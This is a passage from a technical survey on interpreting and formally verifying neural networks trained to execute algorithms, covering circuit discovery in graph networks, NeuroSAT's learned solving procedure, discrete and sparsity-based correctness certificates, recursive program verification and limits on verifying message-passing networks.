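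A more decisive test would be to swap the controllers' hidden states between two runs on different problems of the same size at the end of the planning phase, leaving each memory and its read weightings in place. If each run then gives the answer to the problem in its memory, the memory held the result, but if the answers move with the hidden states, the hidden states held it and the inspector has been looking in the wrong place.

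## Finding out which procedure the network runs

An inspector who can find and decode a network's intermediate results still has to work out the rule that turns one set of results into the next. Correct answers don't reveal it, as the example of insertion sort and bubble sort showed. Training on hints doesn't settle the matter either, because it minimizes a sum,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} + \sum_t \mathcal{L}_{\text{hint}}^{(t)} ,$$

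and a network can lower this sum by improving its final answers while its hint predictions stay poor. Even perfect hint predictions on the training data don't guarantee the right procedure, as the networks with premature floods showed.

A run executes an algorithm faithfully if its intermediate states match the algorithm's. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, distinguish faithfulness from effectiveness, which is how often the answers are right. They found no strong relationship between the two in the graph networks they trained.

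### Hints that make little difference

Saldyt and Kambhampati trained graph networks with an attention mechanism on three CLRS algorithms, then tested them on larger graphs. With hints, the networks averaged 94.8 percent on breadth-first search, 86.6 percent on Bellman–Ford and 11.8 percent on depth-first search. Without hints, the averages were 98.7, 90.1 and 16.5 percent. The averages with hints combine slightly different training settings, so the exact differences are not very informative, but the networks clearly didn't need hints to get their answers. Networks trained on hints predicted the hints well only in the first few steps.

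Saldyt and Kambhampati calculated a network's weights directly from the algorithm, a technique called neural compilation, to see what a faithful network would look like inside. In their compiled Bellman–Ford network, each node's state holds four numbers: its distance so far, whether the search has reached it, its predecessor and its own label. The attention mechanism selects the neighbour that gives the shortest total distance. The smallest version has about 500 parameters. The attention patterns of trained networks slightly resembled the compiled ones in the early steps and then diverged.

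A mismatch of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network could run Bellman–Ford with a different attention pattern. The compilation work also revealed a more basic problem. In the standard design, edge lengths influence which neighbour a node attends to but aren't included in the content the node receives, and the decoder gets the edge lengths again at the end. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore suspect that a trained network may leave part of the distance calculation to the decoder. If it does, an inspector would not find complete running totals in the node states.

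### Decoding the answer early

One way to detect that a network isn't following its intended algorithm is to check whether it has the answer before the algorithm could. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, September 2026) applied this test to the CLRS benchmark's baseline network. Insertion sort takes the elements of a list one at a time and moves each to the left until it is in place among those already sorted. A list of 16 elements takes 15 insertions, and the algorithm doesn't read the last element until the last insertion.

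The network's decoder normally reads the sorted order from the node states after the last step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos applied it after every step on 64 lists, without changing the run. The states decoded to a fully sorted list for 5 of the 64 inputs at step 2, 13 at step 3, 32 at step 4 and 52 at step 10. The reference runs of insertion sort finished at step 14 for 5 inputs and at step 15 for the other 59. After four steps, insertion sort has put only the first five elements in order, so a network that has the full order by then must have used elements the algorithm hasn't reached.

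Mylonas and Spyropoulos point out that they used the decoder at steps where it isn't normally used, and that an early answer doesn't show which other sorting method the network runs. Chance can't explain the result, since 16 elements have about 21 trillion possible orders. The decoder can't be doing all the sorting either, or it would have succeeded from the start.

The shortcut may be for each element to find its predecessor alone, by taking the largest of the values smaller than its own. This would need only one round of messages, because the benchmark lets every element exchange messages with every other and represents the sorted order as pointers from each element to the one before it. Nobody has shown that the network does this, but it would fit with Saldyt and Kambhampati's findings on breadth-first search, which can process many nodes at once, and depth-first search, which has to process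 them one at a time. Breadth-first search still scored 92.9 percent when they gave it much longer hint sequences, while depth-first search scored only 11.7 percent even when they simplified its hints. They hypothesize that training favours algorithms that do many things in parallel, which insertion sort does not do.

The training record also suggests that the network largely ignored the hints. The loss on final answers fell quickly, while the loss on hints barely moved. The published curves cover only 1,000 training steps, a tenth of what Saldyt and Kambhampati used, so the network might have learned the hints later.

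### How much of insertion sort had to be built in

Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a network that does run insertion sort, adapting the discrete design of Rodionov and Prokhorenkova. Each element is a node that exchanges values only with its immediate neighbours in the list. Besides its value *s*, a node has one of six states, such as "left element in the current comparison". After every step the network has to convert each node's state back into a four-bit code for its role, so it can't carry any other information forward. A learned gate *g* on each connection decides whether a value moves across it:

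$$s_v \leftarrow \sum_m g_{mv}\, s_m + \Big(1 - \sum_m g_{mv}\Big)\, s_v .$$

If a 6 is to the left of a 3 and the gates between them are open in both directions, the two values swap. If all the gates are closed, every value stays where it is.

After training only on lists of 16 elements, this network correctly sorted every test list of 64 or 128 elements. It also got every node's state right, even though it was working from its own earlier predictions, so it executed insertion sort faithfully on those tests.

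The designers had supplied most of the algorithm, however. They chose the chain of neighbours and the six states, gave the network the result of every comparison, and trained it on the correct states and values at each step. The next element has to wait until the current insertion is finished, which may happen at the far end of the list. The design therefore includes an extra node that collects information from all the connections and sends a summary to every element. In principle, the network could have learned what this summary should contain from the other training targets, but it sorted no lists, even at length 16, until Mylonas and Spyropoulos also trained the extra node to predict whether the current insertion was continuing or ending. Accuracy then rose to 100 percent at all three lengths.

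This repair suits someone building a network to run a chosen algorithm, but it can't reveal what an existing network does.

### Comparing a network with faulty versions of the algorithm

A network may also run something close to the intended algorithm without matching it exactly. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) compares the answers of a graph network trained on Bellman–Ford with those of the correct algorithm and three deliberately broken versions of it. One broken version compared single edge lengths instead of total distances, one shrank the distances by a constant factor, and one added a little noise to them. The network's answers were closest to the correct algorithm's and far from those of the single-edge version. This comparison is more informative than an accuracy score alone because it rules out a specific simpler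 rule.

They also looked at how the node states moved during a run. Each state has 128 numbers, but when they pooled each graph's states into one vector per step, just three directions accounted for 96.4 percent of the variation. To see whether these movements reflected the algorithm's decisions, they used a trick that changes edge lengths without changing which routes are shortest. One assigns a number *h* to every node and replaces each length by

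$$\hat{w}(u,v) = w(u,v) + h(u) - h(v) .$$

On the four-node graph, setting *h* to 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere shortens the edge from S to B from 1 to 0.5 and lengthens every edge leaving B by 0.5. The route S–B–A–C still has length 4, and Bellman–Ford makes the same choices in every round. Mirjanić and colleagues generated families of graphs this way, and the network's states formed a separate cluster for each family. But graphs in one family also have similar edge lengths, which could also explain the clusters, so a control would need equally large changes that do alter the algorithm's choices.

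The network's errors give more evidence about its procedure. Almost every node with a wrong final predecessor had the right one at an earlier step, and only about 1 percent of nodes never had the right one. Bellman–Ford, by contrast, never abandons a shortest route once it has found it. The network typically made wrong switches between two routes of similar length, and its predicted predecessor was wrong whenever its distance estimate exceeded 1.5. On sparser graphs, where distances are longer, accuracy fell from 93 to 87 percent, but scaling down all the edge lengths restored it. Since scaling changes none of the algorithm's decisions, the fault must lie in how the network handles large values. This network seems to run a version of Bellman–Ford that has limited precision and fails when values fall outside a certain range.

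The network's timing supports this reading. Stopping it early reduced accuracy greatly, as expected if it reached new nodes at the same steps as the algorithm. The opposite happened with insertion sort. But running the network for too long also reduced accuracy, though by less, whereas extra rounds of Bellman–Ford don't change the result once it has finished.

### Tracing a circuit through the weights

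All these methods infer the procedure from a network's states and answers. Circuit discovery instead searches the weights for a small set of connections that produces the behaviour by itself. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, February 2026) adapted it to graph networks using attribution patching, a technique from language model research.

The method needs pairs of inputs that differ in the information the algorithm uses. For shortest paths, a normal input gives the source node a starting distance of 0 and every other node 1,000, a stand-in for infinity. The corrupted copy has the same nodes and edges, but all edge lengths are 0 and the starting distances are swapped. He and colleagues run the network on both and estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output. The score for the connection from neuron *i* to neuron *j* is

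$$\text{score}_{ij} = (z'_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \psi_j} ,$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_i$ are the activations of neuron *i* on the normal and the corrupted input, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. The derivative measures how strongly that distance responds to neuron *j*. Every node in the graph uses the same neurons, so He and colleagues average the scores over all nodes and then over many graphs, and rank connections by the absolute value of the result.

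These scores are approximations. Deleting each connection in turn and rerunning the network would be more direct, but it would take 18,240 runs per input in their main network. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes the derivatives. A slower variant averages the derivative over several inputs between the normal and the corrupted one, and they used 20.

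The highest-scoring connections might not link input to output. MINAR therefore takes the highest-scoring connection, finds the highest-scoring path from input to output that passes through it, and adds that whole path to the circuit. It then repeats this with the highest-scoring connection not yet included. The resulting circuit can always run on its own.

This allows two direct tests. If the circuit is sufficient, the network should still work when the researchers delete everything else. If it is necessary, the network should fail when they delete only the circuit. The tests matter because a ranking based on approximate scores is not proof by itself.

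### Bellman–Ford in ten connections

He and colleagues first applied MINAR to a graph network with two layers, each corresponding to one round of Bellman–Ford. They had trained it on a few small graphs with a penalty on large weights. The circuit contained 10 of the network's 18,240 connections, the fewest that can compute the two rounds, as a theorem about this kind of network predicts. In each round, two connections add a neighbour's distance to an edge length, and three more carry the result through the remaining layers. The minimum over neighbours is built into the network's design and needs no weights.

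The circuit passed both tests. On 300 graphs of up to 200 nodes, the full network had a relative error of 0.0578 by the paper's measure, and the circuit alone had 0.0545. Deleting the circuit raised the error to about 21,871. Networks trained from four other random seeds contained circuits that did the same computation with different neurons.

Of the networks with explicit memory covered so far, this one has the most clearly identified learned procedure, but attribution patching was only partly responsible. Ranking the connections by the size of their weights found the same ten. The penalty on weights had already removed nearly all the others, so the network was almost readable before anyone analysed it.

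That clean-up continued after the network was already doing well on the large test graphs, at about 1,000 passes through the training data. A working circuit still had 73 connections at that point, 31 after 2,000 passes, and 10 by 3,000. Someone watching only the test error would have had no reason to continue training, but the extra passes made the procedure much easier to identify.

In an earlier version of the experiment, nodes did not receive their own previous distance along with their neighbours' offers, so the network had to learn to keep the smaller of the two. The circuit there had 17 connections, and from its weights He and colleagues could read how it did this:

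$$\min(x_{\text{nbr}}, x_{\text{self}}) = x_{\text{nbr}} - \max(0,\ x_{\text{nbr}} - x_{\text{self}}) .$$

If the shortest distance through a neighbour is 5 and the node's own distance is 3, the network subtracts 2 from 5 to get 3. If the distance through the neighbour is 2, it subtracts nothing and keeps 2. Probing the node states would not have revealed this mechanism, because a probe only shows that the states contain the minimum.

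### A shortcut that the test graphs missed

He and colleagues then trained a similar network on two tasks at once, computing shortest distances and deciding whether a node can be reached from the source within two steps. For reachability, the network received a separate flag marking the source, and it could spread this flag from node to node as breadth-first search does. It classified every node in the test graphs correctly.

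The circuit for both tasks together had just 11 connections, one more than for distances alone. That left no room for a separate breadth-first search. The reachability output turned out to be

$$\text{output} = 2.6463 - 0.2927\,z ,$$

where *z* is the network's internal value for the shortest distance. A positive output means "reachable". The network therefore calls a node reachable when *z* is below

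$$\frac{2.6463}{0.2927} \approx 9.04 .$$

This works because nodes the search has not reached still have a distance near the placeholder of 1,000, far above the threshold. It should fail for a reachable node whose distance is large enough. The equation is in internal units, so the real distance that matches the threshold depends on how the network scales *z*. If the scale is close to 1, the threshold lies just outside the training data, where most paths combine a length of at most 4 with one of at most 5.

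Multiplying all edge lengths by 100 would be a simple test of this, because it should push many distances over the threshold without changing which nodes are reachable. Lowering the placeholder from 1,000 to a value below the threshold should cause the opposite error, with the network classifying unreachable nodes as reachable. Moving the source flag to another node without changing the starting distances should change nothing. The circuit alone classified 98.3 percent of nodes correctly, so other connections must account for the rest, and they could shift the point at which the network fails. An inspector would therefore have to run these tests on the full network.

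The test set was large, and its graphs were far larger than those in training, but it didn't target the quantity the network was using. Most of the graphs were complete or had half of all possible edges. As such graphs grow, each node gains more two-edge routes from the source, and the shortest of these tends to get shorter, so the shortcut was less likely to fail on larger graphs. Inspecting the weights exposed the problem immediately, and it also shows which inputs to try.

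### Circuits in a network that performs badly

In the last experiment, He and colleagues trained one graph network on seven tasks from CLRS. Its accuracy on 80-node graphs was 98.3 percent for breadth-first search, but 81.5 percent for Dijkstra's algorithm, 48.2 percent for Prim's algorithm and 36.4 percent for depth-first search. MINAR still found circuits that reproduced much of the network's behaviour with a small fraction of the 99,712 connections in its shared part.

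The tests compare a circuit with the network, not with the correct algorithm, so a circuit can be entirely faithful to a network that gets most of depth-first search wrong. Readers who see a claim of a "faithful circuit" for an algorithm should check whether the researchers compared the circuit with the network or with the algorithm.

The circuits did show which tasks share parts. Those for Dijkstra, Prim and Bellman–Ford, which all use edge lengths, overlapped considerably, as did those for depth-first search and two tasks whose usual solutions rely on it. But these circuits have hundreds of connections, and He and colleagues didn't translate any circuit into a formula or a named procedure. The ten-connection result depended on a network that training had made extremely sparse, and this network was much denser. Knowing which connections matter is a useful start, but an inspector would still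 have to work out what they compute.

### A network with no algorithm to copy

In every case so far, the researchers knew which algorithm to look for. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, had no such algorithm as a reference when they trained a graph network called NeuroSAT. Its task is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes every clause, such as "*x* or not *y*", true. For each training formula, NeuroSAT received one bit indicating whether such an assignment exists. The training data included no assignments or intermediate steps.

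NeuroSAT's memory has a vector for each clause, each variable and each variable's negation. In every round, the clauses receive messages from the variables they contain, and the variables then receive messages from their clauses. At the end, the network computes a numerical vote from the vector of each variable and each negation, and the average determines the answer. Selsam and colleagues trained it with 26 rounds on formulas of 10 to 40 variables. They generated the formulas in pairs, one satisfiable and one not, that differed in a single symbol, so crude statistics about a formula would not help.

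The network classified 85 percent of test formulas correctly. For many rounds, nearly all of its votes weakly favoured "unsatisfiable". On formulas that it correctly judged satisfiable, the votes then switched within a few rounds to a very confident "satisfiable", and the vectors for variables and negations separated into two groups at the same time. Setting one group to true and the other to false satisfied 70 percent of the satisfiable formulas, close to the 73 percent that the network classified correctly. The network had evidently learned to find solutions, although it was trained only to predict whether they exist.

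NeuroSAT also solved larger problems when it ran for longer. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it found solutions for under 10 percent when it ran for as many rounds as in training, and for 25 percent when it ran for four times as many. Selsam and colleagues then compared it with survey propagation, a known method that also passes messages between variables and clauses. On 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded graph problems, NeuroSAT found solutions for 85 percent, while survey propagation on its own solved none. They concluded that the network had learned a different algorithm, but they could not identify it.

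Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, proposed an answer. A standard way to satisfy as many clauses as possible is to replace each true-or-false variable with a unit vector $y_i$, choose a fixed vector $y_0$ to represent "true", and adjust the vectors gradually. One formula for the number of violated clauses is

$$V = \sum_{c}\ \prod_{i \in c} \frac{1 - s_i\,(y_i \cdot y_0)}{2} ,$$

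where $s_i$ is 1 if the variable appears plainly in clause *c* and −1 if it appears negated. For the clause "*x* or not *y*", setting *x* to true makes the first factor 0, so the clause adds nothing to the count. If *x* is false and *y* is true, both factors are 1 and the clause counts as violated. Vectors that point in other directions give values in between, which lets an algorithm improve them in small steps.

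Hůla and colleagues found that a closely related objective improved from round to round in a simplified NeuroSAT. They measured it on formulas with two variables per clause, for which the objective is simplest, whereas the training formulas averaged about four. They also found that the vectors for "true" ended up in the same region for different formulas. Using this, they fixed the variables whose vectors were closest to the average "true" or "false" vector, simplified the formula and ran the network again. With 16 random starting points and this extra pass, the share of satisfiable 40-variable formulas solved rose from 80 to 94 percent. Using 32 starting points without the extra pass gave 89 percent. The vectors therefore carry usable information about individual variables, but many different procedures could produce such vectors.

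In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) counted violated clauses in several related networks. The number fell steeply in the first rounds and then more slowly, with occasional increases. Runs from different random starting points sometimes ended in different solutions or got stuck. The standard relaxation has no such local optima, so the networks can't be optimizing exactly that objective. Mojžíšek and colleagues interpret the updates as gradient steps on an objective that nobody has written down, and leave deriving the equations from a trained network to future work.

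Almost any reasonable solver would reduce the number of violated clauses, including one that flips variables one by one, so a falling count doesn't identify the procedure. To identify it, an inspector would have to predict the network's next set of vectors. One could compute the direction in which a proposed objective improves fastest, compare it with the direction in which the network moves its vectors, and do the same for rival methods. Until someone does this successfully, we can decode NeuroSAT's answer and offer a plausible family of explanations for how it gets there, but we can't specify its procedure as definitely as the one in the ten-connection circuit.

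Networks with the same memory and update scheme can learn different procedures from different training data. One set of training data produced a solver that keeps improving with more time. Selsam and colleagues also trained the same architecture on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. This version reached 100 percent accuracy, apparently by recognizing those contradictions, and the variables involved formed their own group in memory 98 percent of the time. They found no evidence that it had learned a general way to prove formulas unsatisfiable.

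## Proving that a trained network is correct on every input

Reading the weights of the ten-connection circuit for Bellman–Ford comes close to proving it correct, because a reader can see why it should work on any graph. But a proof must exclude every exception, including those that no test has triggered. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask whether enough tests could do this without inspecting the network. They count how many labelled examples it takes to rule out every function in a class except the intended one.

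Proving by testing that a circuit of simple threshold gates is correct can take an enormous number of examples. Adding one gate to a correct circuit can make a copy that fails only when *t* chosen input bits form one particular pattern. There are $2^t$ such patterns, each with its own faulty copy, and each example can expose at most one faulty copy. Ruling out every copy therefore takes at least $2^t$ examples, which is over a billion for 30 bits. In a transformer, adding one attention head and six coordinates to the residual stream has the same effect.

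Exceptions of this kind also arise in ordinary training. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to judge whether a proposed binary sum was correct, 150 each for 8-bit, 10-bit and 12-bit numbers. All passed training and validation checks that used up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each. On new pairs, 1 of the networks for 8-bit numbers made errors, as did 10 of those for 10-bit numbers and 44 of those for 12-bit numbers. The ten faulty networks for 10-bit numbers had no error in common. A tester sampling at random would need about 3.01 million of the 3.15 million test examples to have a 95 percent chance of catching all ten.

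A guarantee therefore has to draw on something besides inputs and outputs, such as the network's design, its weights or the way it was trained. Researchers have used four approaches on networks that run algorithms.

### Checking every transition of a discrete network

In Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's discrete graph network, the choice among the few allowed states starts soft and gradually sharpens during training. Once trained, the network takes the highest-scoring state. All-or-nothing attention gives each node a single message per step, from one neighbour or from itself.

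Edge lengths can take any value, so they don't fit into a finite set of states. The network stores them separately and uses them in attention only to break ties between neighbours whose states have equal priority. It can also update these numbers, but only in ways that the discrete states control. For the number $s_i$ stored at node *i*, the rule is

$$s_i \leftarrow \mathrm{inc}(x_i) + \mathrm{keep}(x_i)\, s_i + \sum_j \mathrm{push}(e_{ji})\, s_{ji} ,$$

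where $x_i$ is the node's state, $e_{ji}$ is the state of the edge from *j*, $s_{ji}$ is the number stored on that edge, and inc, keep and push are each 0 or 1. A similar rule lets a node add its number to those on its edges. On the four-node graph, node B can add its distance of 1 to the length of 2 on the edge to A, which gives 3. The network never has to learn addition, only when to add.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova consider two node states and two edge states enough for breadth-first search. In the published equations, a node's new state depends on its old state and on the state of the node it reads from, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 cases. In two of them, the node is already reached and should stay reached. In the other two, it is unreached and should become reached only if it reads from a reached neighbour.

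An edge's new state depends on its old state and on what passed along it in each direction. Each direction carries nothing, a message from an unreached node or a message from a reached one, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 cases. An attention score depends on the states of two nodes and an edge, and on whether the edge has the best tie-breaking number, which gives 16 scores to compare. With *k* node states and *m* edge states, the number of transitions is

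$$k^2 + m\,(k+1)^2 ,$$

or 22 here and 1,310 with ten states of each kind. (The design also includes a virtual node connected to all the others, which can add cases.) None of these numbers depends on the size of the graph. If the initial states are right and every transition matches the algorithm, the states are right after every step on every graph.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks by hand in this way. The networks also got every node right on all six SALSA-CLRS tasks they were tested on, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, on graphs of up to 1,600 nodes. One network trained on all the tasks together did equally well. Without the restriction to finite states, the same design did no better than the benchmark's baselines.

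The guarantee covers each step but not the decision to stop, because the number of steps in the experiments comes from the reference algorithm. The restrictions also make the network less expressive. A node that reads from one neighbour at a time can't average over all its neighbours in one step, so the network can't express some CLRS-30 algorithms with one processor step per hint. Mylonas and Spyropoulos had to add a node with its own training targets to adapt the design to insertion sort.

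Training also depended on hints. When Rodionov and Prokhorenkova removed them, even for breadth-first search, no network reached a perfect validation score, whatever the number of states or the training schedule. Instead of the intended algorithm, the best networks with *k* node states had learned to label nodes by their distance from the start, and they made errors at distances greater than *k*. A network limited to two node states and two edge states would have too few states for such labels, and Rodionov and Prokhorenkova argue that a perfect score on sufficiently varied validation graphs would then imply correctness on graphs of any size.

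*Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) has since described an attention layer that needs no hints and stays exact on inputs far larger than those it was trained on. The layer keeps a state for every pair of items and updates each state through a third item. This suits route finding, where the best route between two places can pass through a third.

Discretization can also come after training. Papazov and colleagues use a fixed rule to extract a discrete model from a trained grid controller, then verify that the model agrees exactly with the target program. Their certificates apply to the extracted model, and showing that the neural controller behaves the same way requires further assumptions. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova don't need these assumptions because they check the same network that they run.

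### A low training loss as a certificate

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) keep the node states continuous in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*. They prove that a certain kind of graph network implements Bellman–Ford on all graphs if its training loss on a few small graphs is low enough. Each node in their network takes the minimum over its incoming messages, and unreached nodes start with a placeholder larger than the sum of all edge lengths.

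The smallest version has five weights, *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and *w*:

$$h_v = \sigma\Big(w \min_u \sigma\big(a\,x_u + c\,e_{uv} + b\big) + d\Big) .$$

Here $x_u$ is the distance stored at neighbour *u*, $e_{uv}$ is the edge length, and σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. The network computes one round of Bellman–Ford exactly if $wa = wc = 1$ and $wb + d = 0$. Nerem and colleagues show that eight paths of one or two edges are enough to test this. Because σ is linear on each side of zero, the output on each path must be one of four linear functions of the input, and only nearly correct weights fit all eight paths. If the error at every node is below *ε*/20, the output on any other graph is within a factor of 1 ± *ε* of the right answer, plus or minus a further *ε*.

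Eight examples suffice because five weights leave no room for a hidden exception. A realistic network has thousands of weights, so the main theorem adds a penalty on the number of nonzero weights:

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{mean absolute error} + \eta \cdot (\text{number of nonzero weights}) .$$

Suppose the network has *L* rounds of message passing, its internal functions have *m* layers each, and the target is *K* rounds of Bellman–Ford. The network can then implement those *K* rounds exactly with *mL* + *mK* + *K* nonzero weights. When *L*, *m* and *K* are all 2, that is ten weights, as many as in the circuit that He and colleagues later extracted.

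An accurate network needs at least *mL* + *mK* + *K* nonzero weights. To get a single-edge graph right, the functions that update a node need at least one nonzero weight in every layer, which accounts for *mL* of them. Another small training graph requires *K* rounds in which the message depends on both the neighbour's distance and the edge length, which accounts for the other *mK* + *K*. If *η* is small enough, dropping one of these weights raises the error by more than it lowers the penalty.

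Each unnecessary weight adds *η* to the loss. A network whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum, with *ε* smaller than *η*, must therefore have exactly the minimum number of weights. With so few weights, each useful round reduces to

$$h_v \leftarrow \mu_k \min_u \big(h_u + \nu_k\, e_{uv}\big) ,$$

with only two scaling factors left to determine. Paths with various edge lengths in the training set force these factors to be nearly right. If the training set has *M* reachable nodes and the true distance after *K* rounds is $d_v$, the conclusion is

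$$(1 - M\varepsilon)\, d_v \le h_v \le (1 + M\varepsilon)\, d_v .$$

With 50 reachable nodes, for example, a loss within 0.0002 of the minimum guarantees distances within 1 percent.

This guarantee holds for graphs of any size and shape, but only for *K* rounds. Finding longer routes requires running the network repeatedly, which can compound its errors. An error of 1 percent per run could make a computed distance 2.7 times the true one after 100 runs. Nerem and colleagues ran their two-round network three times in a row on graphs of 1,000 nodes and measured an average relative error of 0.0041, compared with 0.0951 for a network trained without a sparsity penalty. Even small errors can change which of two nearly equal routes looks shorter, so a bound on distance errors does not guarantee that the network finds the shortest route.

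*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee training will reach such a low loss. Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of nonzero weights, so Nerem and colleagues penalized the sum of the weights' absolute values instead. They also added eight more paths to the training set because this made training easier. Their two-round network reached a loss low enough for the theorem to apply.

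The objection limits how often the method works, but the certificate is still valid. The minimum loss follows from *m*, *L*, *K* and *η*, so anyone can calculate how far a trained network's loss is above it. An unsuccessful run has to be repeated, but it doesn't give false assurance. In practice, a checker may have to set very small weights to exactly zero and recalculate the loss, because a weight of 0.0001 still counts as nonzero.

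Two other papers build on the idea. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (2026) proposes a differentiable penalty and investigates whether gradient descent finds weights that work on larger graphs. *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proves a similar theorem for a method of simulating physical systems. For that method, a low penalized loss on two-node graphs limits the error on every graph.

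### Proving in advance that training will succeed

*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* addresses training by breaking an algorithm into local instructions, each of which pairs a pattern in part of a node's memory with the bits to output. It trains many ordinary neural networks on the same list of instructions, and the networks differ only in their random starting weights. At run time, the system averages their outputs, rounds each result to 0 or 1 and sends some of the bits to neighbouring nodes.

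Each node writes to its own slot so that messages from different neighbours don't overwrite one another. If no node has more than *D* neighbours, $D^2 + 1$ slots (17 for *D* = 4) are enough to give different slots to any two nodes within two edges of each other.

The proof relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which gives a formula for what infinitely wide networks compute after training. It uses this formula to show that the average output falls on the correct side of the rounding threshold for every bit pattern the algorithm can produce. The theorem covers any algorithm in which nodes repeatedly exchange messages with their neighbours, as long as the number of neighbours and the memory per node are bounded. Execution is exact with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the system averages over enough networks. The number of networks needed grows polynomially with *D* but only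 logarithmically with the number of nodes and rounds.

These conditions are demanding. Ten-bit node identifiers, for example, limit Bellman–Ford to 1,023 nodes. Even for message flooding, the simplest algorithm covered, the calculated number of networks is in the thousands when messages have fewer than ten bits and nodes have fewer than ten neighbours. Flooding was the only algorithm that took little enough computation to test with trained networks. On all trees with seven nodes, accuracy rose with the number of networks and reached 100 percent with far fewer than calculated. However, real networks have finite width, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

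### Verifying a recursive program

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) gave the earliest of these guarantees in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. They used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, in which an LSTM controller calls named subprograms. The controller works on a scratch-pad, such as rows of digits, and reads this explicit memory through movable pointers. The training data are complete records of a program's steps.

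Cai and colleagues changed only these records, so that the programs call themselves. In the original records for addition, one call loops over all the columns, and the controller's hidden state carries over from column to column. In the recursive version, the program adds one column, moves the pointers left and calls itself to do the rest. The architecture resets the hidden state to zero at every call, so the controller's computations for earlier columns can affect later ones only through the scratch-pad.

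This makes the number of cases finite. During one call, the controller sees only two neighbouring columns. The first has at most 10 × 10 × 2 combinations of digits and carry, and the next has 10 × 10 combinations of digits, so there are at most 20,000 cases apart from those at the ends of the numbers. Every longer sum consists of these cases. Without the reset, a tester would have to check hidden states for sums of every length.

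The property that Cai and colleagues verify is

$$\forall i \in V:\quad M(i) = P(i) ,$$

where *V* contains every sequence of inputs that can occur within one call, *M* is the network's next step and *P* is the correct program's. To build *V*, they start with everything the controller could see when the program begins and follow the correct program to find what it could see next, until no new cases appear. If *V* is too small, the proof has gaps. If it contains impossible cases, the correct program may not specify what to do. They then ran the trained networks on problems that produce every sequence in *V*. The networks matched the correct programs on all of them for addition, quicksort, topological sort and a variant of bubble sort.

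Topological sort is the closest of these tasks to search. It orders the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forward, and the program does this with a form of depth-first search. The controller receives the colour of a possible starting node, the colour of the next child and whether the stack is empty. With four possible colours, there are at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations, however large the graph. In a separate test, Cai and colleagues trained a recursive and a non-recursive network on a single record from a five-node graph. The recursive network solved every test graph, including those with 70 nodes, while the non-recursive one solved only 6.7 percent of five-node graphs.

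Every loop whose length depends on the input has to become recursive. The bubble sort program needed three recursive calls. With only one of them, the network sorted 23 percent of three-element lists and no eight-element lists, while the fully recursive network sorted 90-element lists without error. The method also requires few enough possible inputs to list them all. Cai and colleagues note that it would therefore not work for images of handwritten digits.

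### What each guarantee depends on

| Approach | Assumed | Checked after training | Concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete states (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova) | Finite states, one message per node, the right number of steps | Every transition and attention score | Same steps as the algorithm on any graph |
| Loss certificate (Nerem and colleagues) | Minimum pooling, specified training graphs | Loss close to a known minimum | Nearly correct distances after *K* rounds on any graph |
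| Exact learning (*Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks*) | Infinite width, bounded degree, finite memory, correct instructions | Nothing | Exact execution with high probability |
| Recursion (Cai and colleagues) | Finite set of inputs, hidden state reset at each call | Every input sequence possible within a call | Correct steps on inputs of any length |

In every case the designers knew the algorithm beforehand. Three of the approaches also train the network on the algorithm's individual steps. The loss certificate needs only the distances after *K* rounds, but it applies to just one algorithm and a network design chosen to suit it.

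Explicit memory helps by making each update local and repeatable, so that a small set of cases covers every input. But it isn't enough on its own, and none of the four proofs applies to a DNC, which blends many rows in each read and carries a continuous hidden state through the whole run. A DNC that read one row at a time, stored only a finite set of values and regularly reset its controller would be much easier to verify, though probably harder to train.

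### Limits on general verification

*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that no program can take any trained graph network and any property and report whether the property always holds, if the networks classify whole graphs of unlimited size. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle with tiles that each have one word on top and another below. The goal is to line up tiles, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text. With the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the order 1, 3, 1, 2 spells "aabbaaabb" in both rows.

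No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether the tile puzzle has a solution. Sälzer and Lange show how to build, for any set of tiles, a graph network that outputs 0 only for graphs that encode a solution. A program that could always tell whether some graph makes the network output 0 would therefore solve the tile puzzle, so no such program can exist.

Verification is possible for networks that classify single nodes, if the number of neighbours is limited. A network with *k* layers can use information only from nodes within *k* edges, and this neighbourhood can be unfolded into a tree. There are finitely many tree shapes, and for each one the graph network becomes an ordinary neural network that existing methods can check. These trees grow quickly. With three neighbours per node, a tree has up to 10 nodes for two layers and about 3.1 million for twenty. The argument doesn't cover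 a network that runs for as many steps as the graph requires, because such a network has no fixed *k*.

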